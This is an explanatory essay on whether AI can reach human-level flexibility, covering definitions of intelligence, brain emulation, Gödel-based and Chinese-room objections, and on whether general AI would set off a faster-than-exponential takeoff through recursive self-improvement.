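# Can artificial intelligence match human flexibility, and would faster hardware then cause a takeoff?

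## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do tasks people use their intelligence for, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. For most of the field's history, each machine did one such task. General AI (often called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) would be a system that can learn and do roughly the range of intellectual tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

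People design AI systems and computer chips through intellectual work, so a general AI could help with both. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Writers now call this *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. A *takeoff* is a rapid rise in AI capability after general AI exists. Its supposed end point is *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues say the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

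The debate contains two questions that people often argue about as if they were one. The *flexibility question* is whether anyone can build a machine that handles new problems as flexibly as a person does. The *takeoff question* is whether faster chips and self-improvement would then make such a machine's abilities grow faster than exponentially, at a percentage rate that keeps rising.

### Why the takeoff question stands on its own

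The takeoff question is about a conditional. An engineer can know that a footbridge would collapse under a loaded lorry even though no lorry will ever fit onto it, because the claim concerns the strength of the bridge and not the traffic. In the same way, it could be true that general AI would set off a takeoff even if nobody ever builds general AI. (In formal logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true automatically. Nobody in this debate means anything so cheap. They disagree about what general AI would bring about.)

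Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the two claims separate premises. The first claim is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, AI beyond the human level will follow, and then AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers, a philosopher, wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to name the false premise. He also distinguished faster chips from cleverer designs, since either could improve explosively without the other. His second claim differs slightly from the takeoff question. It covers where the process ends and roughly how soon (within decades for each step), but not how growth proceeds along the way, so steady exponential growth might satisfy it.

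Read loosely, the two questions allow four combinations of answers, and each has had at least one defender. Chalmers answers yes to both. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and he thought superintelligence would follow unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevented it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes similar beliefs to many people who work on AI and its safety, who usually also believe that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived.

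Other people expect general AI and no takeoff. Chalmers reports in *The Singularity: A Reply* that Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who wrote a commentary on his article, accepted that machines could be cleverer than people but saw little reason to think that vastly cleverer ones were possible. McDermott's reason was that a series of improvements approaches a limit if the improvements shrink fast enough. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that a milder view of this kind is now common. She thinks many people who are not very worried about AI catastrophe expect general AI very soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly.

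Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, rejected general AI but accepted the conditional, or something close to it. In 1990 he reviewed *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for The New York Review of Books. He held that conscious thought involves something no computation can supply, so computers would never genuinely understand anything, however fast they ran. But he wrote that if he was wrong, people would ultimately have to face a picture like Moravec's, in which machines match human capacities and then quickly surpass them. He granted only that machines would overtake people, and he did not discuss growth rates.

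The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, in another of the commentaries, answered no to both questions. He argued that AI cannot reach the human level because human minds exceed what any Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can do, and that a machine within the Turing machine's limits could never create one beyond them. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within those limits, which would leave plenty of room for a takeoff inside them.

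Some positions are harder to assign to one question. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no discontinuity even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs, because people will still do the essential, hard-to-specify work between those tasks. This is at least partly a doubt about flexibility, although it sounds like a no to the takeoff question. A machine that needs people for that work is not yet general, and the takeoff question applies only once general AI exists.

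### What "as flexible as a person" could mean

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. An agent's score is a weighted average of the reward it would collect in every environment that a computer program could describe. Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight.

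Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it plays only chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked so far would do better. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter also don't know how people would score, so "human level" on this scale is unknown. Much of the human brain is specialised for input from the human senses, and they accept that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

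Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills. On this view, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, though only in a version of the game with 16 characters out of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days reliable ways to win.

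Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale because human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at navigation puzzles in two dimensions but nearly helpless in four. He would compare machines with people only on tasks that people encounter, with both starting from similar built-in knowledge.

Legg and Hutter noted that a faster learner can be less capable at present. A young child, for example, adapts fast, but an adult can do far more today. They argue that whether the child is as intelligent as the adult depends on how long the child has to learn.

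A more practical test of generality is whether a system can do most of the jobs people are paid to do. Small changes in wording greatly change when experts expect such a goal to be met. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, the date for even odds is 2116.

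Aguilera Briones also shows that the same systems can pass on one reading and fail on another. The test case is the claim that current generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) is already general AI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passes if the measure is performance but fails if it is efficiency in learning new skills. It stays open if the measure is paid work, because evidence that the systems can replace people in their jobs is lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may well get different verdicts. Their verdicts could still differ from one reading to another, because performance, learning and employment are different quantities.

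The definition of general AI at the start of this section requires breadth, and the phrase "including unfamiliar ones" means it also requires learning. Genewein and colleagues use a looser definition, median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which a system might meet with very wide knowledge even if it learned rather slowly. The difference matters for takeoff because research consists largely of unfamiliar problems.

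### How today's leading systems work

Each leading system is built around a large language model, which takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. The model is a *transformer*, a kind of neural network made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a vast set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, every position in the text draws information from earlier positions, most of all from the relevant ones. For example, the model can use the word "river" early in a sentence to determine which kind of "bank" appears later. In the second step, the layer processes each position separately.

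*Pretraining* sets the network's weights. Developers start with random weights and run trillions of words of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Predicting the last line of a worked sum well requires something like arithmetic, so the network learns a good deal besides grammar.

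A pretrained network only continues text. To make it useful, developers apply *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as answering a question or repairing a program, and each attempt gets a score from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether the program runs. Training then shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Extra computation when a model is used also helps. Before answering, the model can produce pages of intermediate steps, try alternatives and check results. The software around it can run several attempts in parallel and keep the best. The software can also supply tools. When the model outputs a correctly formatted command, such as a web search, a calculation or a file edit, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. Engineers call a system an agent when it repeats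 this loop many times in pursuit of a goal.

The weights usually stay fixed during all of this. A model can pick up a new notation from a few examples in its input, but it loses what it learned once that text is removed, unless the software has saved notes. A model capable of *continual learning* would retain what it learns from experience during use, without separate retraining.

Definitions that measure learning are awkward to apply to a model with fixed weights, because one has to decide what the learner is. Chollet treats the network and its training procedure together as the intelligent system, and the frozen network as a "skill program" that the system produces. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale is a learning method, so it should be compared with a way of training models, not with a trained model.

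### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, so its percentage growth rate is constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Singular growth is the kind of faster-than-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model.

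| Year | Linear (adds 2 a year) | Exponential (doubles each year) | Faster than exponential, not singular (squares each year) | Singular (infinite at year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | infinite |

Singular growth can look slow for a long time, and here it only catches up with linear growth at year 4. But its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 5. The squaring column, by contrast, is finite at every date.

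Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent models of self-improvement have conflated these two fast cases. The cases differ in their *generation time*, the time one round of improvement takes, from using an AI system to having the better one it helped to make. In the squaring column every round takes a year, and with a fixed generation time no singularity can occur, however large the gains. Singular growth requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such models mean that AI progress might follow the curve for a while, possibly a long way up, until some limit slows it.

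The shape of growth also depends on which quantity one plots. *Effective compute*, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, already grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues put the rate at about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending on them (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that rate, ability grows exponentially too if it rises in proportion to effective compute, but only linearly if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Someone who predicts a takeoff therefore has to show that the percentage growth rate of ability, not just of effective compute, will rise.

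## The case that human-level general AI can be built

The simplest reason to think that people can build general AI is that the human brain already does what such a machine would have to do, and the brain is a physical object. Chalmers turned this thought into an argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
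4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. If every possible obstacle counted, the conclusion would be the truism that AI will come unless something prevents it. A discovery that the problem is too hard for people would therefore make the argument fail rather than count as a defeater, because it would show that they never had the capacity. Chalmers admits that some obstacles, such as a shortage of resources, are hard to classify.

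### What it would take to copy a brain

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. Anyone who rejects this must hold that something non-physical helps drive the brain and that nothing artificial could do the same work. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this much stronger claim. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

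The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus, like Penrose, denied that a conventional computer program could do everything a brain does. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require a conventional program. If the brain depends on some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses the same process.

The claim that people will be able to emulate a brain is harder to assess. By emulation, Chalmers means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition: an emulation must produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that produces the right outputs in another way is only a simulation. For example,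 a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

To emulate a brain, researchers need its wiring diagram, a description of how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the rules by which connections change with experience. They probably also need to model the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave. Neuroscientists published the wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons in 1986, and that of a fruit fly, with 140,000, nearly 40 years later. They have also reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In a human sample of about that size, they have fully checked 104 neurons.

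The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost more than eight trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how the neurons behave, and nobody has yet recorded every spike from over 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Models built on the fly's wiring correctly predict some neural responses involved in feeding and grooming, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

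This is slow progress, but Chalmers allowed for centuries. The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in that time. Chalmers guessed in reply that scientists would simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He added a second century for the remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, and conceded that these guesses were not science. The body and surroundings matter because other commentators thought human intelligence depends on embodiment and culture. If it does, Chalmers said, builders could give the system a robot body and others to interact with, or simulate those too.

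The emulation argument is therefore much better evidence that general AI is possible than that it is close. It holds even if nobody chooses this route, because it only requires that people could build general AI by copying a brain.

### Why behaviour is enough for this argument

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulated brain might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because he uses "intelligence" to mean behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that produced the outputs of a brilliant engineer would change the world in the same way whether or not it was conscious.

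The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued for the opposing view in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every conversation anyone could type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but his point is about what the word "intelligent" means. Chalmers can accept this point because he doesn't infer a mind from good answers, but his conclusion leaves open whether the machines would understand or feel anything.

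The stipulation still requires human-level flexibility, because a system's dispositions include what it would do in situations it has never faced, such as the first month of an unfamiliar job. A machine that matched a person's dispositions would have to learn that job about as well as the person would.

### Evolution as a precedent

Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight to guide it. Engineers can set goals, keep records and discard bad ideas before building them, so they should be able to produce it much faster. His more precise premise is that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so a critic has to claim that the process had supernatural help, used something non-mechanical, or needed extraordinary luck.

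Evolution's success on Earth tells us very little about how hard it is to produce intelligence, because that success may have been luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this point in their commentary. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a billion. In a large enough universe it still arises somewhere, and everyone who wonders how hard it was lives on one of the planets where it did. They would see a history of success whether the odds were one in a billion or one in a thousand.

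One answer is the *self-indication assumption*, the principle that a theory becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If intelligence arises on one planet in a thousand instead of one in a billion, a million times as many planets are inhabited, so the principle multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by a million. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the principle, but it is hard to trust completely because it shifts the odds this much before anyone has examined another planet.

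The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and octopuses became clever independently. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses had not become clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain their intelligence. Octopuses therefore show that evolution can reach a fairly high level of animal intelligence more than once. But they don't do mathematics, so they leave open how much luck the remaining steps to human intelligence took.

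Plotnitsky also doubted that people could reproduce a history as complex as evolution's. Chalmers answered that people need only some process that ends in an intelligent system, and that this process could take quite a different route. He still gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, behind the argument from emulation, because of the worries about luck and complexity.

### How much power and computation the brain uses

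The human brain shows that human-level intelligence does not require an impractically large computer, at least on hardware like the brain's. Published figures for the brain's power use mostly fall between about 12 and 25 watts, which is less than many light bulbs use.

The brain's computation is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows which of its physical processes matter for thought. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass between neurons. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of them arrive each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point).

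Another method uses physics to find an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't think the inference from this to a limit on FLOP/s is conclusive. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

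Estimates for copying the brain's biology are much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 study by Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, depending on how much detail the model includes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the goal is to copy the brain or only to match its performance. A machine that only has to match its performance may be able to leave out most of the chemistry.

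Computers reached the lower part of these ranges some time ago. In 2020 a graphics chip costing around $10,000 delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't make either of them a match for a person, because a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough data transfer and the right software. Finding that software by training takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but about a billion times as many to learn how. Chalmers concluded in 2010 that software was the main obstacle, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years.

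### The record of learning systems

Progress on software since then is the main reason many people now expect general AI within decades instead of centuries. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helped for a while, but each time a more general method, which relied on search or learning and could use more computation, overtook it.

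In image recognition, for example, programmers spent years specifying by hand which edges and textures a program should look for. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet learned its own features from labelled photographs and easily beat those programs in the field's main competition. In the board game Go, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played about five million games against itself, and surpassed an earlier version that had studied human games and beaten one of the world's best players. Large language models have extended the pattern, since one network trained on text can now translate, program and summarise, tasks that used to need separate systems.

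Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Algorithms have improved too, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. *Scaling laws*, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, have predicted quite well how performance improves with more computation, though only over a limited range and with some failures.

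Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, conclude from these trends that general AI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". They expect that models can make up for a shortage of good training text by learning from data they generate themselves, through practice in simulations and in the real world. But they think current methods may equally well reach their natural limits by the end of this decade. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build general AI, so they know the technology well and also have a stake in its success.

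The record is good evidence that general learning methods beat hand-built ones, but weaker evidence that they will reach human flexibility. Go has a winner and a labelled photograph has a right answer, so a training program can score millions of attempts with little effort. Much of what people do at work can't be scored this way. Chalmers also pointed out that pioneers of one AI method after another had made predictions that seemed reasonable but failed, and he thought this should temper anyone's optimism.

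### The claim that general AI already exists

Some people think human-level general AI already exists. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to computer science. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and argue that current language models have it. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person has either.

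Chen and colleagues sort the evidence by difficulty. At the level of ordinary conversation, judges in one test took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual people for human. At the expert level, models win olympiad medals and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues place revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any people achieve, above that level. They add that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way.

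In *AI and the human mind*, a reply later published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that the two cases are not alike. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text. He argues that this mechanism explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to credit them with intelligence as well. Establishing general AI would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully account for.

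This standard seems too strict. No machine whose workings engineers understood could meet it, and people would fail it too once neuroscience had explained the brain. We can also know that a network learned to predict text without knowing what it computes to predict well. Bergen says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more testable objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high scores can hide a lack of flexibility, especially when developers train models on material that resembles the tests. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. They also played down the mathematical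 problems AI had solved by then, but harder results later in 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

Much of the dispute is about learning. Critics point out that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is a fair reply if intelligence is measured by performance, but not if it is measured by how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet proposes.

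Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, makes a weaker claim. Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely write. A system can be general in this sense long before it reaches the human level, so his claim could be true even if nobody has yet built general AI as defined here.

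After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, industry leaders also claimed success. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." Both companies profit from such announcements. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Two pioneers of AGI research were unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than a person despite having read far less.

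## The case that human thought is not computation

The dispute over whether current models already count as general AI is mostly about how well they perform. An older dispute is about whether any computer could think as people do, however good its program. *Computation* here means following a finite list of definite rules one step at a time, as a Turing machine does. Lucas and Penrose used a theorem of logic to argue that minds can do something no computation can. Searle argued that following a program never amounts to understanding, and Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on things nobody can write down as rules.

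### Gödel's theorem and what Lucas drew from it

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements taken for granted, and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent system includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and a computer could check its proofs, then some truths of arithmetic have no proof in it.

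Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be read as a statement about formulas. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If G had a proof, the system could check that proof and so also derive the denial of G, which would make the system inconsistent. In a consistent system, therefore, G has no proof, and since this is what G states, G is true.

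The system can also reproduce this reasoning, and so prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could prove its own consistency, it could then prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines:

1. A machine applies a finite stock of rules to a finite stock of starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
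2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An engineer could add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences doesn't help, because the procedure for adding them is also a definite rule. Alan Turing had objected that a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to, because his opponent has to propose one particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas can then find that machine's Gödel sentence.

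### Knowing that one is consistent

The argument's weakness is in its third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To have an advantage over the machine, the person must know that it is consistent.

Lucas defends this step by arguing that humans are consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answers that anything can be proved in an inconsistent system, whereas people won't assert just anything, and they withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict. He regards their contradictions as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a sound machine. He adds that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, so a mind that is not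 a machine may still have good informal reasons to believe that it is consistent.

These are fair points about people, but the argument requires knowledge about a machine. If someone gives Lucas a program as complicated as a brain, he can't infer anything about it from his confidence in himself unless he already knows that it matches his own mind. He could say, "If this program is me, then it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true," but if the program really is him, it can output the same statement.

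Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how much knowledge the third step requires. Adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Knowing that this system is consistent therefore requires knowing that the hypothesis is true, which no mathematician knew in 2018. No computer can determine for every system whether it is consistent, so an argument that people surpass computers can't start by assuming that people can.

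Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are arithmetical problems that no human proof could settle. He believed the first but didn't think he could prove it. Koellner describes a formal framework that grants almost every assumption Lucas's side could want, including an ideal mathematician who knows every logical truth and never believes a falsehood. William Reinhardt proved that the framework's assumptions are consistent with this mathematician being a machine, but not with its knowing which machine it is. Timothy Carlson later proved that they are also consistent with the mathematician knowing that it is a machine, without knowing which one.

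So Lucas's conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions he made explicit, though it could still be true. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians aren't fully convinced by such arguments but disagree about exactly what is wrong with them.

### Penrose's repair

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In his careful version, mathematicians do not find truth by using an algorithm they could know to be *sound*, meaning that it yields only truths. Chalmers accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) but sees no threat to AI, because people may be running a sound algorithm that is far too complicated for them to recognise as sound.

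In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to close this gap. He argued that people could check their own algorithm, since its axioms would be obvious to them and they could hardly doubt its rules. Chalmers objects that a simulated brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. One can always construct an equivalent list, but its "rules" might be as complicated as the brain.

The same book has a cleverer argument, which most reviewers missed. Suppose that a system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′ is sound too, because the added statement is true on this supposition. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just worked out that it is true using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains both. This is a contradiction,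 so I am not F.

Chalmers, adapting an idea from Daryl McCullough, traces the contradiction to the premise that a thinker knows their own reasoning is sound. Anyone who believed the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would be wrong. A thinker who is certain of never being wrong therefore concludes that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so they also believe it. The contradiction arises whether or not the thinker is a computer, so it can't show that the thinker isn't one.

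Penrose (1996) answered that the difficulty disappears if the thinker claims certainty only about statements that a particular computation will never stop, since the troublesome sentence is not one of these. This may well show that a mind can safely trust itself within limits, but it hasn't produced a valid proof. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found the argument invalid in a natural formal theory of truth and provability, in which nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's "either/or". *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way.

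All of this concerns an ideal mathematician, but real ones make mistakes and die. Penrose replies that their mistakes are correctable, and that a computer could not strive towards a standard of correctness that lies beyond computation. Maudlin (1995) objects in *Between The Motion And The Act* that a person produces only a finite number of words in a lifetime, so some program could in principle print all of them. Penrose finds this unreasonable because the program would need an impossibly large table of replies, like the one Maudlin imagined, and someone who understood the questions would have had to write that table.

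He also predicted that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. In 1996 he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding conversation he had invented for a robot in his book. Language models now converse in that way, and some have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This does not affect the argument about ideal mathematicians, but it does undermine the idea that good conversation and original mathematics require something no computer can do.

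### Quantum physics in the brain

If mathematicians do something that no computer could simulate, and their brains obey the laws of physics, then some physical process must be impossible to compute. Penrose expects to find it in an undiscovered theory that would unite quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, with the physics of everyday objects. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells.

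Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not be enough to support the claim that human thought is not computation. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a conventional one, but a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, given enough time. The physicist Max Tegmark doubted that microtubules could sustain even ordinary quantum states for long enough to matter. In 2000 he calculated that disturbances from their surroundings would destroy these states in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain processes involved in thought take a thousandth of a second or more. Hameroff and the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that he had modelled the wrong kind of state. They calculated a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short by a factor of at least ten, but they suggested ways the cell might make the state last longer.

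Chalmers adds that anyone who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to accept the proposed physics. He also doubts that this physics would explain consciousness, since it would be just as puzzling for a quantum process in a microtubule to give rise to experience as for a computation to do so.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) had in mind programs that answered questions about short stories, such as those written by Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although this wasn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that these programs literally understood the stories.

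Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and his replies are answers to the questions. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so the program can't give it understanding either. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules about the form of symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

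According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know that a certain symbol means "hamburger".

This doesn't settle the matter, because a man might contain something that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the philosopher David Cole's version of this idea. Suppose someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone in the room understands the questions, it is a mind created by the running program, with different memories and opinions from Searle's. Searle's ignorance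 of Chinese would then not be evidence that this other mind doesn't understand it.

Searle found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man does not. Paul and Patricia Churchland thought such intuitions unreliable. They noted that someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light is not electromagnetic. The critics have shown that the program could create a mind that understands even though the man does not, but they haven't shown that it does.

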